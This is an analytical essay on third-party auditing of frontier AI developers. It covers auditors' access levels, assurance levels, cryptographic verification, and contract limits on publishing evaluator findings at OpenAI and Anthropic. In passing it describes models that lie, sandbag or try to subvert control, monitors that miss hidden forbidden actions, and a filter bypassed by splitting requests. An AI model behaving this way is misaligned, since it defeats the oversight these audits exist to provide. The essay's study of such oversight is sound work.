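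In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit. It reveals little about the system's design, works on any type of model, and provides evidence about the particular system under audit. They also argue that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this holds only if the developer passes on the system's real answers and the system behaves the same way when it is being tested. The two papers disagree less than their arguments suggest, because Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more than black-box access and ask which ones do.

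*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests basing evaluators' access on how much a model has changed. Black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while grey-box access suits a significant jump in capability and white-box access a step change. The paper also treats time as part of access. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some assessments last more than 20 working days. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the model and repeat those that go wrong.

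The main objection to deeper access is that auditors could leak what they learn. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers, which would return results without releasing the weights. Auditors could also work in secure rooms on site, under confidentiality agreements. Some combinations of results would still let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so someone would have to settle disputes over particular requests. Casper and colleagues point out that developers regularly recruit each other's researchers, so employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how. They are less sure that a company could enforce its rules as firmly on visiting auditors as on its staff.

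By the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators still had only black-box access.

### How much access, data and compute an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues tested whether more queries or more computing power could make up for less access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied each probe's size, number of queries, and access to the model's inner workings. If a probe with little access and many queries did as well as one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor could use extra queries in place of access.

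In the first of their three tasks, the probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people:

fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap depends entirely on the model's outputs, which were available to every probe.

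In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to one query as its answer to another. Goyal and colleagues measured how well the probe detected these false reports by the chance that it would rate a random false report as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however many queries they had. Access to the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, and access to the model's internal layers added about another 0.11.

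The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On the same measure, access to one internal layer added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with access to one layer scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000, while a probe with no internal access scored 0.90 with 3,000.

Those scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. When Goyal and colleagues tested the best-equipped probes on other kinds, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model pretends to be worse at a task than it is, probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data often made things worse, perhaps because the probes had learned the details of one kind of lie. An auditor could accurately report a 99% success rate at detecting lies and still miss the kinds that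 matter.

The results support Casper and colleagues on manipulation and lying, but not on every task. They also suggest that a rule on auditors' access should specify queries and computing power. But the models in the first two tasks were tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the charts of the trade-offs show the best of 64 runs for each combination, so a typical auditor would do less well. None of the tasks tested whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, which is the question behind most risk classes. The probes also had no access to documents or staff.

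Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that partly fills this gap. Several teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but the team that could only send queries did not. The experiment doesn't show whether access to the weights or to the data made the difference.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much checking supports its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. A level describes how confident the auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so an audit at a high AAL could still conclude that a company's safeguards are poor. The costs in the table are rough estimates.

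| Level | Time and cost | What it adds | What could still escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off, plus a few documents and interviews | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, interviews across the company, and repeats of some of its tests | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
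| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Tampered monitoring systems, collusion and compromised chips |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Checks on the hardware, tamper-evident records, several independent teams and surprise inspections | Methods of cheating that nobody foresaw |

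At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for anything she can't test through queries. She might report that in three weeks she found no evidence that M could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, she relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself, and she checks that the model she tested is the one the company deploys. She could catch carelessness or selectively reported test results. AAL-3 should expose most concealment, and AAL-4 is for a company that is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to the verification of arms control treaties and think that an agreement between the United States and China might need it.

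They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be practical by the middle of the year, and the two higher levels in 2027 at the earliest, and only if large investments began soon. They count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at AAL-1. METR's present access at Anthropic seems to go well beyond that, but it would not meet AAL-3, which leaves no part of the company off limits. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit.

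The levels would stop companies from describing a brief test and a year-long inspection with the same word. But a single number can hide how uneven an audit was. An auditor might have excellent access to staff and none to the model's internals. Several contributors to the proposal also work for organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if developers adopted it.

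### What published reports leave out

To place an audit on this scale, a reader needs to know who did it, how long it took and what access the developer gave. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between 2023 and early 2025, to see whether they included such facts. It scored each report from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) in each of nine categories.

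| Category | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluation covered | 1.25 |
| How the evaluators did it | 1.15 |
| Justification of the methods | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity, such as selection, pay and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

Only seven reports covered access and resources, and only three covered integrity. Those three mostly described contracts with the people who provided human scores for comparison, not with the evaluators. Twelve reports covered the evaluators' expertise, but only three covered their background. Four mentioned peer review or another quality check before publication. None listed obsolescence criteria, which are the changes to a model that would make the findings out of date.

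Thirteen of the 20 reports were developers' own papers and model cards, so it may not make much sense to ask how the company selected its auditor. But the other seven, from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes, all scored zero on integrity, and only three of them disclosed anything about access. The study measured how much the reports disclosed, not how good the evaluations were, so a careful evaluation would score badly if its report disclosed little. The study also predates the embedded evaluators of 2026.

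Existing rules do little to fill these gaps. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 21 laws, standards and company policies and found that eight required or recommended disclosing facts about integrity, while two required or recommended disclosing facts about access and resources. They propose that every audit come with an "audit card" covering all nine categories. Most of these facts would not help an attacker. The public could learn that an auditor had ten days of black-box access and a fee from the developer without seeing any test questions. Small evaluators may not have time to fill in the card, and readers would still have to trust its contents.

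### Who should do the auditing

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied who audits what in nine high-risk industries, mostly in the United States. Public bodies were more involved where the possible harm to others was severe, the risks were uncertain, compliance was costly to verify and the information was sensitive. In less critical areas, efficiency mattered more, and private auditors did more of the auditing. They therefore want public bodies to take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those with grey-box or white-box access. Private firms could examine a company's governance and security and run black-box tests, under public oversight. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff for this work.

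The study describes how these industries divide the work but does not measure how effective that division is. It assumes that auditing is effective when the type of auditor suits the type of risk. If regulators in those industries have chosen badly, AI policy modelled on theirs would repeat their mistakes.

Brundage and colleagues would leave most of the work, including white-box tests, to private auditors. They doubt that governments can recruit enough specialists or keep up with new models, and they don't want any one institution to have too much power over AI oversight. Recent American experience partly supports them, since the government's own testing body has little money and no permanent head. But private auditors may depend on the companies they judge. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when a few large clients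 provide most of an auditor's income.

A standards board would supervise auditors without auditing developers itself. The American model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit equivalent for AI, with standards that the government approves. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could also run a public website listing each developer's auditor and the auditor's latest conclusions. Such a board could catch an auditor who falsely claimed to have run a test. It would help less if the whole profession relied on a weak test, unless the board's own staff could recognise the weakness.

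The two proposals agree on public oversight and disagree mainly about who should see inside the models. A public body could instead appoint private auditors and pay them with a fee charged to the industry. The developer would have no say in who audits it, and the government would not need to hire every specialist. Stein and colleagues discuss publicly appointed auditors and mixed funding, and Brundage and colleagues also want to end auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audit.

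### Supporting a claim without publishing the evidence

Any auditor may have to convince people who can't see her evidence. A cryptographic commitment lets her prove later that she fixed her criteria before the test, without revealing them at the time. It works like a sealed envelope that no one can open early and whose contents she can't change.

Suppose the auditor will give M ten hacking tasks, and M fails the audit if it completes more than a secret limit, m. She sets m at 3 and picks a random secret number, r, between 0 and 10. In this case r is 5. She then calculates:

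commitment = remainder when 2^m × 3^r is divided by 23

Since 2³ × 3⁵ = 1,944, which is 84 × 23 + 12, the commitment is 12. She publishes 12 and runs the test, and M completes four tasks. She then reveals that m was 3 and r was 5. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get 12. If the developer persuaded her to claim that the limit had been 4, with the same r, the remainder would be 1, and everyone would see that it didn't match the published 12.

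No one can work out the limit from the published 12, because for every m from 0 to 10 some r gives 12. With numbers this small, however, an auditor who wanted to pretend that m was 4 could find by trial and error that r = 9 works, since 2⁴ × 3⁹ also leaves 12. Real commitments use numbers hundreds of digits long, for which no one knows a practical way to find a second match. For a long document such as a test plan, the auditor would normally use a hash function, which turns a file and a random number into a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file.

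The White House could use this method for its secret threshold for frontier models. It could publish a commitment now and later let a judge with security clearance check that officials had applied the same threshold to every developer. But a commitment doesn't prove that anyone ran the test honestly. An auditor could also make several commitments and reveal only the convenient one, unless she had to register a single dated commitment. Above all, a commitment doesn't show that the test is a good one, since a limit of 3 might be far too high, or the ten tasks might be too easy to reveal anything.

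Secure hardware can run the test without showing the developer the questions or the auditor M's weights. Some chips have a sealed area, called a secure enclave, whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The developer loads M's encrypted weights into the enclave, and the auditor loads her encrypted questions. A program that both sides have inspected then runs the test and releases only the score. The chip also produces an attestation, a signed statement identifying the program that ran, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's records.

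Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the British institute have tried such a system on Nvidia chips, though only with small models that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties still have to be online at the same time. An attestation is only as reliable as the chip and its manufacturer, and someone with physical access might tamper with the hardware. The attestation shows that a particular program ran, but not that the developer loaded the same version of M that its customers use. To show that, the developer would have to commit to the weights it deploys and let the program check the loaded weights against that commitment. The score would still be misleading if M deliberately did badly or if the questions missed the real danger.

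A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman claims that two balls differ in colour, and a colour-blind man doubts it. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or not, and asks her whether he did. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. If she is right every time, he can be nearly certain that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know what colour either one is.

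A developer could use a more elaborate version to prove how M performed in a test. It would first commit to M's weights and then run M on the auditor's questions. The proof would show that the answers came from those weights and that M refused, say, at least 99% of the requests. To produce the proof, software turns M's calculation into a huge set of equations. The auditor, who never sees the weights, makes random checks that a false result would almost certainly fail. Such a proof would prevent the trick in the second task that Goyal and colleagues studied, in which the developer passes off the answer to one query as the answer to another.

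The obstacle is the amount of computation, since a frontier model does an enormous number of calculations for every answer. Charnock and colleagues think that privacy tools of this kind need to become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably at scale. Even an efficient proof would cover only the weights the developer committed to, and it would have to be combined with a check on which model the company deploys. It also couldn't make up for poor questions. Suppose a developer proves that M refused 4,990 of 5,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, but every request was in English and M refuses such requests much less often in Korean. The proof would be valid, and only someone who had read the questions could point out the problem.

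## Who decides what an audit report may say

An auditor who finds a serious fault in a model may need the developer's consent to publish the details. Reuters reported in October 2026 that developers' contracts with some evaluators can bar them from publishing confidential information without the company's permission. Technology companies typically impose such terms on the firms they work with, but most of those firms aren't responsible for informing the public about the dangers of the companies' products.

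### From draft to publication

The contract defines what is confidential. An embedded evaluator may see how the developer trains M, and the developer has a good reason to stop her from publishing that. But some agreements cover all "non-public information", which includes nearly everything she learns inside the company, so the developer could remove her main finding. A contract can also put a whole subject off limits, such as models the company hasn't released.

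The developer's staff review the auditor's draft and can catch mistakes that an outsider would miss, such as a test on the wrong version of the model. They can also ask for changes of emphasis. If the auditor moves a finding from the first page to an appendix, or changes "failed" to "could be improved", the finding stays in the report but fewer readers will see that it matters.

The developer may then redact the draft. Suppose the auditor writes that M's monitoring system missed 40% of forbidden actions in a test, and explains how M hid them. The developer could reasonably remove the explanation until it has fixed the system. If it also removed the figure, readers would learn only that the system missed some actions, which is true of almost any system. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders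 need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

Readers of a redacted audit report may not know that anything is missing. The most useful notice of a redaction gives its location, the reason for it and its effect on the conclusion. A notice can itself reveal a secret, since a blacked-out line in a list of models would show rivals that an unannounced model exists. But without a notice, readers may take a gap to mean that the auditor found nothing.

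Finally, the parties choose when to release the report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles for outside assessors OpenAI published in September include time to fix flaws before publication. This delay protects users while a flaw remains unfixed. Without a deadline, though, it could last until customers have adopted M or a newer model has replaced it.

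### The Hugging Face investigation

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research carried out the six-day investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for their experiments.

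OpenAI set the range of dates the investigators could examine. It agreed at the outset that they could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on how to describe each redaction. In case they failed, the investigators put a statement on the first page confirming that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

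The noted redactions include some figures and part of one agent's name. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, for intellectual property reasons. The investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. Readers can see where a paraphrase replaced a quotation, but they can't check whether it is fair.

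OpenAI also gave feedback on matters other than secrets, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Their first-page statement doesn't cover these edits, and outsiders can't compare the drafts. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a report like theirs might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this concern affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stand by their substantive claims. The admission is to their credit, but it means a developer can influence a report without removing any of its text.

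The evidence also improved because OpenAI read the drafts. The company had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back for two more days after their first report raised questions about how it had put the data together. In their second report, the investigators noted that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts on a third visit. If OpenAI had seen the report only on publication, the investigators would have had to publish with those gaps.

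OpenAI wrote its own report on the incident, drawing partly on the investigation. The investigators did not see this report before publication, so they could not correct it as OpenAI had corrected theirs. Still, as Platformer points out, nobody required OpenAI to publish this much detail, and the investigators' report is 91 pages long.

### The monitoring pilot

METR and Redwood accepted much tighter terms for their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. CNA reported on 22 October that OpenAI had received a 61-page internal report and that the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions.

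There was a good security reason to keep the full report private, since it described weaknesses in a system OpenAI was using. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, METR and Redwood also said they had not intended the pilot to give the public full transparency about the system.

Security doesn't explain why the evaluators couldn't disclose redactions. An attacker would gain nothing from a note that OpenAI had removed two passages and that neither affected the conclusions. Without such a note, readers of the summary can't distinguish the evaluators' omissions from OpenAI's redactions. The case for withholding the rest of the 61 pages may also be weaker now if OpenAI's unverified fixes work. The evaluators said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

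The same two nonprofits, working at the same company in the same summer, could therefore tell readers about redactions in one report but not in the other. Their rights depended on what they had negotiated each time.

### The October negotiations

In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

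Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learn how its models operate and build a working relationship with it. OpenAI replied that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

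Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but the companies' replies are largely compatible with what those sources said. Anthropic confirmed that it wants approval rights over some reports. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over the whole text, but it wouldn't need one if it could redact enough of the report. A right of approval lets a company block a report because it dislikes the conclusion. A right of redaction is supposed to cover only secrets, but it still gives a company a great deal of control if "confidential" includes everything non-public.

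It is unclear which of Anthropic's rules will apply to Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, which will do the embedded evaluation. Anthropic said in September that it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, it could approve the reports of a firm it pays and whose parent company is its business partner. METR, which Anthropic has worked with before, should decide for itself what to publish.

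Anthropic has some reason to treat new evaluators differently, because they are more likely to misunderstand what they see. But Anthropic could correct their mistakes by commenting on a draft, without having a right to approve it. An evaluator that needs approval for its first reports may also learn to write the kind that get approved. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

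### The evaluators' open letter

Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, the signatories call for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. They also set a condition on evaluators' other business with the developer, which Accenture would struggle to meet.

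An evaluator who meets only one of these conditions may still produce a poor report. If the developer shows her only its safest systems, she can have complete control over her findings and still have little to report. If she has broad access but fears losing it, she may soften her report. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The Hugging Face investigation supports her claim, because even unpaid investigators who praised OpenAI's cooperation worried about how developers would react.

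Retaliation is hard to prevent because a developer can choose another evaluator next time. A multi-year contract would weaken that threat. The White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that developers signed in September, provides for independent evaluation but does not specify how to conduct it, so developers can still reject the letter's conditions.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A company could let an evaluator publish its full report and still train its next model as planned.

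### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication. The four assessors do different work under different terms.

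Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will look for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them or their successors. Apollo plans one report on whether training encourages this, and another on whether models do it in tests or internal use and whether OpenAI could detect it. Each report will include the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

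Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms for these reports, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo calls its permission to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" rights. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also refuse to show Apollo information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it might reflect badly on the company.

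The ban on hiding bad news will be hard to enforce, because most bad news from inside a company is also confidential. Apollo could check whether OpenAI would have removed the same kind of fact if it had been flattering. For instance, if OpenAI had published a detection rate of 99% for one monitoring system, it would struggle to justify withholding a rate of 60% for another as a trade secret.

Apollo is also restricted in what it can publish from conversations with employees. Suppose an engineer mentions that staff switched off a monitor for a week during training. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally attests to it or if Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

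The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, since the engineer may have misunderstood what happened. But when Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI learns that someone has talked and may be able to guess who. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee with a serious complaint is unlikely to make it under those conditions.

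**Transluce**, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit takes no payment and has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

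The restriction on internal models is significant because Transluce will have access to at least one. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked on released models but failed on the internal one, the public would learn only that they worked on released models. OpenAI has some reason to keep unreleased models secret from rivals, but the restriction has no exception for a serious danger and no stated end date. The restriction would be more proportionate if it expired when OpenAI released the model.

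The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. This list may be more useful than a notice of redaction, because a notice covers only information the assessor has already seen.

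METR will first look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR had proposed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Its work is closer to technical help than to an audit. Boise State Public Radio reports that the assessors will be able to publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information.

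Critics have objected more to the limits on access than to editing. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI control much of what the assessors investigate or give each of them different terms. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had fired, said the company was quietly walking that promise back. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

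The firings may also affect future reports. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not OpenAI was right, its remaining staff now have a reason to tell the assessors less, and a right to publish would not give the assessors the information that staff withhold.

### The developers' case

Developers mainly worry that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters. An evaluator at OpenAI might learn which training methods failed and then go to work at Anthropic. Options under discussion include having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

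This is a serious worry, but control over reports does little to address it, because an evaluator who changes jobs takes what she remembers with her, regardless of what OpenAI has redacted. Confidentiality agreements and cooling-off periods address it more directly, though such restrictions also have drawbacks. A ban on working at two companies at once, for example, would make it harder to compare companies and would make evaluators more dependent on each client.

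Redaction is better suited to protecting information that rivals or attackers could use. A developer may also be right that an evaluator has misunderstood a complicated system after only a few weeks, so developers have good reason to see a draft and have their objections recorded, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

Because outside access is mostly voluntary, developers can also argue that if they can't protect their secrets, they may let in fewer evaluators, and the public will learn less. The Hugging Face investigators let this possibility affect their report. Developers can make the argument honestly if they ask only for control over defined secrets and readers are told about it. It is a poor reason to give them control over conclusions or tone, since the public loses little if a company that admits evaluators only when it can shape their verdict stops admitting them.

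Reuters notes that the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings. An accusation in a report, whether true or false, could therefore be very expensive for a company.

### Evidence instead of verdicts

Ajeya Cotra thinks the argument over who controls an evaluator's conclusions leaves out the more important question of whether readers can see the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes for herself, not for METR. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for outsiders simply to verify companies' safety claims, most of which are too vague to prove or disprove. She thinks evaluators should investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust the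 evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions.

She expects three benefits. Developers could learn safety practices from one another in enough detail to copy them, which is hard to arrange privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from fast development, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

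The last benefit is especially relevant to redaction. If an evaluator publishes only the verdict that M's safeguards are adequate, readers can't tell whether she investigated carefully. If she also reports how many transcripts she read (say, 200), how she chose them, and what she counted as a failure, a critic can object that 200 is too few or that the selection was biased. A developer that wanted to soften the verdict would then also have to change the evidence.

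Competitors would learn from the same details, which Cotra counts as a benefit and developers fear. Both could be right, because a description of how a company monitors its models may help a rival make its own models safer and also reveal how the company trains its models. Her proposal works best for evidence about behaviour and safeguards that reveals little about how to build a more capable model, and there will be arguments about disclosing other evidence.

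Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make complete transparency impossible. The Hugging Face report includes an appendix on methods, but not the instructions the investigators gave to the AI agents that helped them analyse the data. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can. That seems optimistic, since she had access to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and the public has 30 quotations. But readers know far more than they would from a verdict alone, and they know how OpenAI limited the quotations.

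Apollo instead looks for evidence that would disprove specific claims, such as the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert control. It also wants public reports, so it may agree with Cotra about disclosure. More specific claims make it easier for readers to see when the published evidence doesn't support the verdict.

### Certifying the redactions

An outside reader could also certify the redactions on the public's behalf. She would compare the full text with the public version and decide, for each redaction, whether the developer had a legitimate reason for it and whether the conclusion would look different with the passage restored.

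In the earlier example, M's developer removes both the 40% failure rate and the explanation of how M hid its actions. The reader would accept removing the explanation until the flaw was fixed. She would probably reject removing the figure, because it gives an attacker little help and changes how worried people should be. If the developer refused to restore it, she would refuse the certificate and publish her refusal. Apollo Research has done something similar. For Claude Opus 4.6, its list of assessments, *Scheming research*, records only that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment.

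The statement on the first page of the Hugging Face report is close to a certificate. Its authors had seen the full text, and they vouched that no further redaction was important to their conclusions. But the report was their own, and they had negotiated its wording with OpenAI, which made the redactions. The statement also covers only whether the redactions were important, not whether they were justified. It would still have been true if OpenAI had removed a trivial but embarrassing fact for no good reason.

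Anthropic's risk reports would be a good place to try full certification, because any external reviewers already get a nearly complete text. A reviewer would need only the right to publish a page on whether the redactions were justified and whether they changed what readers would conclude. Her judgement would supplement Anthropic's own justifications, which may be very general.

Whoever certifies redactions should not depend on the developer for their next job. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will have the complete version of Transluce's findings and could compare it with the redacted one, but its members oversee OpenAI and might share the blame for a bad result. The standards board that Brundage and colleagues propose would be a better choice. The developer could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the full text, so that a court that later obtained the text could check that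 nobody had altered it.

A certificate would not cover evidence the auditor never saw or findings she softened before anyone redacted them. Transluce's list of refused requests deals with the missing evidence. The auditor could expose softening by giving the certifier her first draft and the developer's comments. The certifier could then report whether the conclusion changed between drafts, without revealing secrets.

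The table compares what each arrangement allows.

| Arrangement | Who can block publication | Who can redact | Whether readers learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI, for any non-public information | OpenAI | Yes, through notes in the text and a statement on whether anything else important is missing |
| METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot | OpenAI, for sensitive information; the parties agreed to publish only a summary | OpenAI | The evaluators can't independently disclose redactions |
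| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI, for employees' accounts that it won't attest to and Apollo can't establish independently | OpenAI, on request, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, Apollo can explain the effect of redactions and disclose refused attestations |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The contract bars all results about internal-only models | OpenAI, on request | Yes, if the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
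| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI says it does not seek approval of full reports | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI says evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions |
| Evaluators Anthropic has worked with before | Anthropic says the evaluators decide what to publish | Not covered in Anthropic's reply to Reuters | Not covered in the reply |
| Evaluators new to Anthropic, possibly including Faculty | Anthropic, through its right to approve reports | Anthropic, by making changes a condition of approval | Not covered in the reply |

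## What the law requires to be disclosed, and to whom

OpenAI's contracts with its four assessors give each assessor different rights to publish. A law can set a minimum level of disclosure that developers cannot negotiate away, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed such laws. Each law requires developers to make some information public and to give some only to officials.

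### Which recipient can use what

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed dividing safety information by who could act on it. Only governments would receive details of how a developer trains and deploys its models, such as the data and computing power behind a model still in training. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information on safeguards and on risks, including test results, accidents and near misses.

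Officials have powers that no other recipient has. If M's developer reports that M has become good at designing viruses, officials can propose more tests, warn laboratories or draft new rules. But a report is useful only if the agency receiving it can keep it secure, understand it, act on it and judge it impartially. Kolt and colleagues suggest that cyber findings might go to a cybersecurity agency and biological findings to a biosecurity agency, rather than all going to one office.

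Developers that learn of a fault in another company's model can look for it in their own. If M's staff find that users can get past a filter by splitting a request across several conversations, a rival that hears of it could test its own filters that week. Only developers that contributed reports would receive them, so none could learn from its competitors while hiding its own problems. Independent experts would help officials decide what to ask for, especially in fields where the government has few specialists.

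This plan builds on the system cards that developers already publish, but it does not include the general public as a recipient. Three of its ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind. Leaving out the public is a serious omission, because customers need to know M's limits and faults before they rely on it, and voters need enough information to judge whether officials responded properly. Legislators mainly need to see patterns across companies, such as a rise in accidents. A court needs the underlying records, but usually only once there is a dispute.

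Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously. They suggest protecting companies from legal liability for what they report, and removing company names from the versions that competitors and experts see. But so few companies train frontier models that readers could often guess which one a report described.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but its main duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

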